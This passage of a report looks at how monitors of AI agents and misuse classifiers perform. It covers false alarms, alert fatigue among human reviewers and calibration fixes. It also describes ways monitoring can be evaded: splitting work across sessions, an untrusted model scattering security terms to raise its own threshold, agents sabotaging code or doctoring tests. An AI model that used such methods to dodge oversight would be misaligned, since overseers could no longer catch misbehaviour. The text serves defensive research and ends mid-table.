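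Evidence about cybersecurity filters in use consists mostly of individual cases. Filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's incident responders, which is a clear example of false alarms. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. To know whether those classifiers distinguish attacks from legitimate security work well, a developer would also need to run them on legitimate work and count the blocks.

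The published figure closest to a false alarm rate in real use is 0.4%, for Claude Code's auto mode. It combines all subjects, so the rate for security work could be much higher.

### When an investigation can't determine the purpose

To measure a false alarm rate, someone has to decide which flagged cases were harmless. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five biology cases in which this was difficult even after an investigation. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

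In one case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of peptides from animal venoms and a system for optimising their properties. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas covered paralytic as well as painkilling targets, and the work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins. Even with information about the researcher's institution and country, which a monitor would usually lack, investigators could establish only that the work could produce either medicines or harmful compounds.

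In another case, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The research might have contributed to vaccines or made the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because a military institute was to carry out the work, even though the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. The institute's role is part of the context (C) in Schwarz's formula, and a reader would not learn of it from the scientific plan alone.

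By contrast, the classifier didn't intervene when Claude helped with a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicants wanted to learn how these viruses disable the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening them. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to disable the immune system. Neither the earlier block nor this approval is clearly an error, because the right label depends on what someone later does with the results.

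A user may not know the purpose of their own request. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a similar programme used an AI model, a monitor could classify each researcher's intent correctly and still miss the purpose of the work.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom case and in a similar case about toxins because the users had evaded its regional restrictions, a rule it could enforce without knowing what the research was for. Using enforcement records to evaluate a monitor therefore requires deciding what counts as harmful. These two cases are misses if every banned account counts, since the classifier let most of the work proceed, but not if only proven intent to cause harm counts.

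Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Institutional affiliation, like topic, may therefore justify a closer look, but it doesn't determine whether a project is harmful.

The company concludes that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm in highly technical dual-use areas, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. Better training won't remove this limit, because a monitor that reads only the text must give identical requests the same score, whoever sends them.

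Cases that reviewers can't decide also make the false alarm rate uncertain. If reviewers examine 100 flags, confirm 10 as harmful, clear 40 and can't decide about the other 50, then between 40% and 90% of the flags were false alarms. The range won't narrow unless the reviewers get more information. A filter looks better if the company counts only the 40 cleared flags as false alarms than if it also counts the 50 undecided ones.

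The purpose of harmless-sounding work can be just as hard to see. The threat report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers, draft tender documents and request quotes for goods that Anthropic thinks were probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request seemed mundane by itself. Groups developing weapons software also split their work across many sessions to hide its full nature.

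According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect harmful patterns that only appear across many requests. This may help more in the procurement manager's case than in the venom researcher's, because the researcher's full record was still ambiguous.

### Why flag counts can't establish topic bias

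GovAI's main criticism is that the two companies don't publish enough for outsiders to judge how well offline monitoring works. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach human reviewers. For example, if a monitor flagged 90% of the attacks and a second stage kept 60% of those, reviewers would see only 54% of the attacks.

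OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in open-ended real work. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

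A small number of alerts is poor evidence that agents rarely misbehave. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would detect serious problems. Anthropic did not discover that its evaluations had unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
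- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers;
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate;
- the delay between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, since the detection figures mean little otherwise. Outsiders would learn much more about missed misbehaviour from these disclosures. None of them covers false alarms, so a company could follow every recommendation without revealing whether its monitor flags security or biology topics too often.

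Publishing the number of false alarms on each topic wouldn't be enough either. In an invented example, a company reports 100 false alarms in a month, 60 from security work and 40 from web development. Its agents produced 100,000 harmless transcripts on the two subjects combined. The monitor might seem biased against security, but that depends on how the 100,000 divide:

| Harmless security transcripts | Harmless web transcripts | False alarm rate, security | False alarm rate, web |
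|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 94,000 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% |

The same 100 flags could come from a monitor that is over 20 times as likely to flag harmless security work as harmless web development, equally likely to flag either, or six times as likely to flag harmless web development.

A very low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate on one topic for the same reason. This example again assumes that OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts came from 20 million sessions. If 20,000 of those sessions were harmless security work and 500 of the alerts were false alarms from that work, the false alarm rate for security work would be 2.5%, but the rate for all sessions would be at most 0.005%. OpenAI has reported nothing to suggest that its alerts are distributed this way, but the totals don't rule it out.

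The missing totals should be easy to collect. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all transcripts on a topic are harmless, so the topic's total is a good estimate of its harmless count. A company could label a random sample of its transcripts by subject without judging whether any were harmful. In a sample of 10,000, a topic that made up 5% of the work would appear about 500 times, which is enough to estimate its share to within about half a percentage point. Counting flags before and after the second stage would then show whether that stage corrects a topic effect or adds to it.

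A higher false alarm rate on security transcripts would not prove that the subject caused it, since longer transcripts or commands that resemble attacks could also explain it. The company would have to run the kind of matched comparison described earlier to separate these explanations.

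## How people review alerts when most are false

When a reviewer clears a correct flag by mistake, a real case is missed, so reviewers' misses add to the monitor's, as do those of an automated second stage. Reviewers can miss real cases because they have more alerts than time to read them, or because they have learned from repeated false alarms not to take alerts seriously. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have plenty of time. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, security teams, air-traffic control and laboratories, where researchers have studied these problems for much longer than anyone has reviewed the work of AI agents.

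### Too many alerts for the time available

Suppose four reviewers each spend five hours a day on flagged transcripts and need ten minutes for each one. Together they can read 120 a day. If 200 arrive, they can leave 80 unread or spend only six minutes on each. Leaving some unread raises the share of alerts that never get a decision, which the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the uninvestigated rate. Shortening the reviews is harder to detect, because every alert still gets a decision and only the quality of the decisions falls.

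Medical software provides some of the best data on alert overload. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The software reminded them about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warned them about dangerous drug combinations and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

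Clinicians' acceptance rate was about 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no measurable difference. The density and repetition of alerts therefore seem to matter more than total workload. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

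Reviewers who reject an alert may be right to do so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and that experts judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Similarly, an AI developer whose reviewers clear 95% of flags can't tell from that figure whether the monitor is raising false alarms or the reviewers are dismissing real problems.

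### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

The closest existing job to reviewing AI transcripts is probably that of an analyst in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one such centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day.

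For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and other practitioners' figures varied widely. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200.

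Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, a tool may correctly report outdated versions of Java that a company has chosen to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. The distinction may help explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a significant problem.

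When an AI monitor flags authorised malware analysis, the alert is usually a benign trigger. The agent did handle malicious code, and the reviewer has to find out whether the agent was authorised to do so. Analysts said that this kind of judgment depends on knowing the organisation. One team, for example, investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

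Other alarms came from vocabulary alone. One company had a customer that sold a "drop table", which the interviewee took to be a folding side table. Every sale set off a database attack alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

Analysts can often reach the right verdict without being able to explain it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. An AI developer who wants to use reviewers' explanations to correct a monitor might likewise find the explanations unreliable even when the verdicts are right.

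If nearly all flags were false, reviewers with 83% accuracy would also escalate many harmless cases, because the low base rate affects their verdicts as it does the monitor's flags. Suppose one flag in 160 is real and reviewers are wrong 17% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases. For every real case, they would escalate about 27 harmless ones.

### Loss of trust and the habit of dismissing

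Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because a miss is worse than a false alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can then reduce operators' trust, which makes them respond to alarms more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Distrust of alarms may have contributed to the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool raised a high-risk alarm about the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed it to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have doubted the alarm, but one incident can't show how often distrust causes such failures.

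Responding to fewer alerts can be a sensible use of time. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. Someone who does this still weighs the evidence, and should respond more often when the alerts improve. Someone acting out of habit, however, may dismiss an alert without reading it.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for a habit of dismissing alerts among 1,152 physicians at a hospital campus in Singapore. A new alert reminded them to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter, which can cause infection. It appeared whenever they opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the removal or gave a reason to keep the catheter. The physicians dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, and about four in five dismissals took less than three seconds.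 Their average time on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds on the first exposure to 2.4 on the sixtieth.

The researchers measured the strength of each physician's habit, H, with a simple learning rule:

new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the latest alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1 and H starting from zero, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. When a physician's H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. This pattern fits a self-reinforcing habit. But some physicians may have been postponing the decision, since the alert would return.

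Ancker and colleagues found no such decline when they followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one, a flu-vaccination reminder, had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. The two studies measured different things, and physicians can dismiss alerts faster without accepting fewer of them. Monthly acceptance rates may also hide what happens over dozens of exposures to one alert. Even in New York, clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders about a patient if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

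Interviews suggest that people may not read alerts that look familiar. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described recognising an alert without remembering which drugs it mentioned: "I just know that this is not relevant to me." Someone reviewing an AI monitor's alerts might treat the fortieth malware transcript the same way.

### Air-traffic controllers who kept responding

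A high false alarm rate does not always make people ignore real alarms. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts warning controllers that aircraft were coming too close together. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers there responded more slowly.

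The controllers were already watching the aircraft, and often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. They could ignore a false alert because they had seen that it was false, not because they distrusted the system. Someone who reviews AI transcripts after the event usually has no such independent view, and would probably never open a transcript that the monitor hadn't flagged.

The false alarm problem in the study by Wickens and colleagues was also milder than in many other settings, since more than half of the alerts were real. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 91% of low-altitude warnings to controllers handling en-route traffic were nuisances, but Wickens and colleagues did not study those warnings. Results for drivers are mixed too. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*,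 drivers in some simulator studies complied less with systems prone to false alarms, while in others compliance was similar at different false alarm rates.

### More misses when real cases are rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This could happen because people demand more evidence before deciding that something is a target, or because they stop searching sooner. Either change could occur without an alarm system or any loss of trust in one.

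Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists doing their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 100 breast scans, 50 of which showed cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The additions raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single laboratory session, so half of what they read showed cancer.

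| | Cancers missed | Healthy scans wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to find some. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the misses in normal work, because it should have been higher when the patients seemed real.

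Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, d′) from the amount of evidence a person demands (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. Applied to the table, these formulas give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in normal work, so the radiologists demanded more evidence when cancer was rare. Their sensitivity also fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, which might be because they searched more hastily or because the settings differed in other ways.

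*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria consistently rose, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

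Reviewers see only the cases a monitor flags, so the prevalence of real cases they face is the monitor's precision. A monitor with fewer false alarms therefore saves them time and may also help them recognise the real cases among the flags.

This prediction may not hold when reviewers get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category to include milder cases as it becomes rarer. Deciding whether an agent's behaviour is "concerning" resembles sorting more than finding a tumour, and reviewers may rarely learn whether they were right. They could therefore start escalating trivial behaviour instead of missing serious behaviour. Experiments on picture searches can't show which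 is more likely.

### When false alarms cluster on one subject

In the worked example, the sensitive topic accounted for 62% of reviews, and only about one in 160 of its flags was real, compared with one in 17 elsewhere. Reviewers who noticed the difference might start to dismiss flags about malware after a glance. They would then be least attentive to the subject where the monitor detects the most. This is an inference, because none of the reviewer studies described here varied how false alarms were distributed across subjects.

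Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers' alertness may depend on the type of alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as declining responsiveness to "a particular type of alert", though it adds that the fatigue may spread to other types. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that expectations can be specific to one kind of target. People searched for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters, and the researchers planted extra targets, with feedback. When more of the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding real Ts, with limited benefit for Os. If reviewers' expectations work the same way, finding real misbehaviour in ordinary work may do little to keep them alert to misbehaviour in malware research.

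The nearest real case is in air traffic control, where the false alarms had predictable causes. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 collision alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, of which 313 were false. In 258 of the false alerts, the system had mistaken false or duplicate radar tracks for separate aircraft. Seven of 26 controllers said they suppressed the alerts, and the other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. There was only about one alert a day, so their volume can't explain the suppression. With just two valid alerts, the study couldn't show whether controllers would miss a real one.

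Reviewers can safely dismiss a predictable false alarm when the feature they recognise proves that it is false. For example, a collision alert between an aircraft and a duplicate track of itself can't be real. The subject of a transcript doesn't prove that an alert is false, because malware also appears in the transcript of an agent preparing an attack. A reviewer who dismisses alerts because of their subject can therefore miss a real attack, just as the monitor raises false alarms by relying on subject.

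In the example, the monitor flags 80% of misbehaviour on the sensitive topic and 26% in ordinary work. The developer would catch a smaller share on the sensitive topic only if reviewers were less than a third as good at recognising real cases there as in ordinary work. The drop that Evans and colleagues measured, from finding 88% of cancers to finding 70%, is far too small to have that effect, but habitual dismissal could be enough. If reviewers dismissed 91% of the sensitive flags whatever they contained, as often as the physicians in Singapore dismissed theirs, the developer would catch only about 7% of misbehaviour on that topic.

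Spending less time on the sensitive flags could still be reasonable. An ordinary flag in the example is about nine times as likely to be real, so ten minutes spent on it would probably achieve more, unless a miss on the sensitive topic would be much worse. But the choice may become hard to correct. If reviewers miss real cases in malware transcripts because they no longer read them properly, their records will seem to show that there are none.

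A team may also automate these dismissals by adding an exception for the subject to its software. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how such exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of security-detection rules. An exception can remain in place after the reviewers who knew the reason for it have left.

### People who review AI agents' work

Users who approve an agent's actions one at a time are in much the same position as clinicians, because each request interrupts other work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave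 the user too little information to judge it. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

People who have time to inspect an agent's work still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on programming tasks. They ran tests and looked at the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be a poor basis for deciding which cleared transcripts to check again.

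More readable records may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing detailed display, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

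Specific evidence about behaviour seems more promising. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students made 1,080 judgments about whether an update to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. They saw the changed code alone, the code with three records of the agent's runs, or the code with the results of automated tests. The tests reduced both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and the gap between the students' confidence and their error rate fell from 19 to 8 percentage points. This question was precise enough to test automatically, but questions about whether an agent had good intentions rarely are.

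None of these participants worked through a long queue of mostly false alerts, so the studies show how hard the judgment is but not how it changes with repetition. Evidence from hospitals and security centres is a better guide to the effects of repetition, although it doesn't transfer directly. A clinician can dismiss an alert in two seconds and return to the patient, whereas an AI reviewer's main task is to read the transcript. AI reviewers will probably dismiss fewer alerts by reflex, although skimming a 50,000-token transcript could have the same result. Security analysts are more like AI reviewers than clinicians are, because they also read technical records, lack context about who authorised the work and may face an adversary who wants to look harmless.

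According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts each week, drawn from roughly 100,000 flags. Software discards about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags first, so these reviewers may have enough time for each transcript. They could still miss real cases if few of the 50 are real.

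## Remedies and how well they have worked

The easiest remedy for a monitor that over-flags one topic is to give that topic its own threshold without changing the monitor. In the worked example, where a sensitive topic adds 1.5 to every score, raising that topic's threshold by 1.5 would cancel the effect. The developer of a real monitor doesn't know the size of the effect, but can still set the threshold from harmless transcripts.

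### A separate threshold for each topic

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that judge a new case by its rank among stored ones. In its group-conditional form, applied to topics, the developer:

1. fixes the list of topics and the monitor, including its prompt;
2. collects transcripts on each topic that people have confirmed as harmless and that played no part in building the monitor;
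3. scores them and stores the scores by topic;
4. counts, for each new transcript, how many of the n stored scores on its topic are at least as high, and calls this number k;
5. flags the transcript if (1 + k) / (n + 1) is at most α, the false alarm rate the developer will accept on that topic.

With 999 stored transcripts and a target of 1%, the monitor flags a new transcript if at most nine stored ones score at least as high. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which here means that a new harmless transcript is as likely as any stored one to take any given rank. The new transcript then has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%, however the scores are distributed.

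The fraction in step 5 can't fall below 1 / (n + 1), so a target of 5% needs at least 19 harmless examples per topic, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which applies the method to robots that can decline to act, gives the same minimum of 19 examples per task. With fewer examples than the target requires, the monitor flags nothing on that topic. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) proved in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that a fixed rule can then keep the guarantee only by never flagging, if it uses only that topic's examples, ignores their order and assumes nothing else about the scores.

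The minimum number of examples gives weak protection, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With 99 examples and a 1% target, the monitor flags anything that scores higher than all 99. If scores never tie, the true false alarm rate will exceed 1% for about 37% of such sets and 2% for about 14%. With 999 examples, the rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% needs at least 299 examples, and with exactly 299 the rate would average only 0.3%, so the monitor would miss more of what it is meant to catch.

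*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) measured this problem in software that checks surgical video for a view the surgeon needs before cutting. Calibrating each group of videos separately removed most of the excess errors on videos that experts disagreed about, but a single calibration broke at least one limit in 19% to 32% of resamples. In one test, a stricter rule confirmed 6 of 62 adequate videos on time, compared with 11 under the guarantee that holds on average.

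The closest test on text is *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,000 harmless emails to set one threshold for all harmless mail, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate was 0.8%, compared with 4.0% under an ordinary tuned threshold, but its detection of phishing and spam fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, and its detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. The two models gave only 11 and 10 different scores, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores, and it then detected 73.2% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. An agent monitor that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 has the same problem, and no choice of threshold can correct a topic effect of half a point.

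Bista and colleagues recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 harmless examples. They also found that the guarantee on the false alarm rate can fail when the harmless material changes. A small classifier calibrated on one collection of harmless email had a false alarm rate of 2.1% on another, about twice its target. A change of topic could also make the guarantee fail, which is a reason to calibrate each topic separately.

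### What equal false alarm rates cost

Aiming for the same false alarm rate on every topic lowers detection in sensitive work. In the worked example it falls there from 80% to 37%, a good trade only if less than about 21% of misbehaviour is on that topic. A developer with an estimate of r, the ratio of the odds of misbehaviour on the two topics, can choose thresholds between the extremes. The sensitive threshold should exceed the ordinary one by

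1.5 − ln(r) / 2

If r is 5, the gap is about 0.7. Each row below uses about 1,000 reviews a week:

| Thresholds (sensitive, ordinary) | False alarm rate, sensitive | False alarm rate, ordinary | Detection, sensitive | Detection, ordinary | All misbehaviour detected if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (2.65, 2.65) | 12.5% | 0.4% | 80% | 26% | 37% |
| Equal false alarm rates (3.83, 2.33) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
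| Set for r = 5 (3.12, 2.42) | 5.3% | 0.8% | 65% | 34% | 40% |

The total changes little, but the monitor misses very different misbehaviour. The developer should therefore also consider how severe a miss would be on each topic.

Topic-specific thresholds also depend on labeling each transcript's topic correctly. Suppose the developer uses the equal-rate thresholds, but the labeling software mistakes a tenth of the harmless malware transcripts for ordinary work. The monitor would flag about 20% of those, which raises the false alarm rate on malware from 1% to 2.9%. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the software labels a transcript in which the agent doctored a software test as malware work, the monitor applies the higher threshold and has a 3% chance of catching it instead of 37%. An untrusted model might exploit this by scattering security terms through its work, if the terms changed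 the topic label and raised the suspicion score by less than the increase in the threshold. Taking the topic from the assigned task, and not from anything the agent wrote, would prevent this.

Many transcripts have several topics. Ten overlapping topics can form up to 1,024 combinations, most with too few examples to calibrate a threshold. Aldirawi and Guo show that a developer can instead calibrate each topic separately and combine the results. For a monitor, this means flagging a transcript only if its score exceeds the threshold for every topic it belongs to. This keeps each topic's false alarm rate within its target, but the monitor may flag fewer transcripts than the targets allow and so miss more of those it should catch.

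### Controlling an error rate over a whole task

A monitor that scores an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold for the whole sequence instead. Their monitor gives a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below λ. From n labelled safe sequences, they find the share that would set off an alarm at any step, R(λ), and choose the highest λ for which

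(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate they will accept. This is the earlier rule applied to each sequence's most suspicious step. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets.

Both versions were tested on step-by-step mathematics, where an unsafe sequence is one with a wrong answer, and on two sets of harmful text. False alarm rates stayed within the targets throughout. In mathematics, alarms for wrong answers came about halfway through the sequence, earlier than with a more complex method.

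How much harm the monitor caught depended on the scores it started with. It detected nearly all harmful outputs when the scores came from a small model trained for that task. On red-teaming conversations scored by Llama Guard, detection levelled off below 80%. The safe conversations in that set are ones where the attack failed, so they resemble the harmless but alarming transcripts that a monitor of agents has to clear. Scores that took less compute did much worse. In mathematics, with a 30% false alarm target, the monitor caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers using a separate scoring model, but about half using the answering model's own token probabilities. That comparison used false alarm targets of 5% to 50%, far above what most review teams could handle.

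With labelled harmful sequences, a developer can use the same procedure to limit misses. The false alarm rate then depends on the scores, and Schirmer and colleagues found that it was high when they required few misses.

The guarantee again assumes that the calibration data comes from the same source as the work the monitor will see. It also applies to all topics combined, not to each topic separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a pooled threshold can satisfy such a limit in the majority group and break it in a minority one. Malware analysis could easily be a minority group in a monitor's calibration data.

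### When an update moves the scores

A threshold can stop working even if the agents' tasks stay the same, because an activation probe reads a model's internal state, and the developer will eventually replace that model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes on open models to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

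The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that comparison and changed by no more than that in any other.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. In the worked example, though, adding 1 to every score would raise the false alarm rate in ordinary work from 0.4% to 4.9%. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In one set of 120 cases where the false alarm rate had clearly moved, a uniform shift accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 32, and the shift and change in spread together did so in 103. After the Mistral update, a middle-layer probe also flagged 48% of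 XSTest's harmless but alarmingly worded questions, up from 5.3%.

Eight of the ten increases were among the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-following one. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled in two of them. The two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference. The one large decrease was in the second group, where the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while its AUROC barely changed. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed both kinds of failure.

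A simple repair is to reset the threshold after the model is updated. Shire and Kim did this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and using the new scores. This required no new labels and, in all nine comparisons in the first group, returned the average false alarm rate to within about 2% of its target (for example, 0.98% instead of 1%). Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection lost in the update. In the Mistral case, the probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 39.6% before the update.

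Separate thresholds add to this maintenance, since the developer has to keep a stored set for every topic and rescore all of them after each update. Monitors that read text also need this maintenance when the monitor itself changes. Bista and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the scoring model or its prompt.

### Rebalanced data, matched pairs and hard negatives

If a monitor gives harmless and harmful cases on a topic the same scores, new thresholds can't separate them. Separating them requires a better monitor, and the most direct way to get one is to change its training data.

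Dixon and colleagues rebalanced the training data for their classifier of toxic comments by adding harmless text containing the over-flagged identity words. This narrowed the differences in false alarm rates between words without lowering overall accuracy. By the figures given earlier, adding only about 3,300 harmless comments containing "gay" to a data set of nearly 128,000 would make the word equally common in toxic and harmless comments. But rebalancing works one word at a time, and the developer has to know which words cause false alarms.

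Matched examples go further, because they also remove shortcuts that nobody has listed. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested them on probes that watch AI agents for injected instructions. The usual training data takes its harmless examples from other moments in attacked runs, so a probe can do well by learning when attacks tend to arrive. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers added the same moments from runs without an attack, along with harmless notices in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks without the formatting, as harmful examples. These are median results across six open models, at a fixed threshold:

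| Share flagged | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar, matched training | New applications, usual training | New, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
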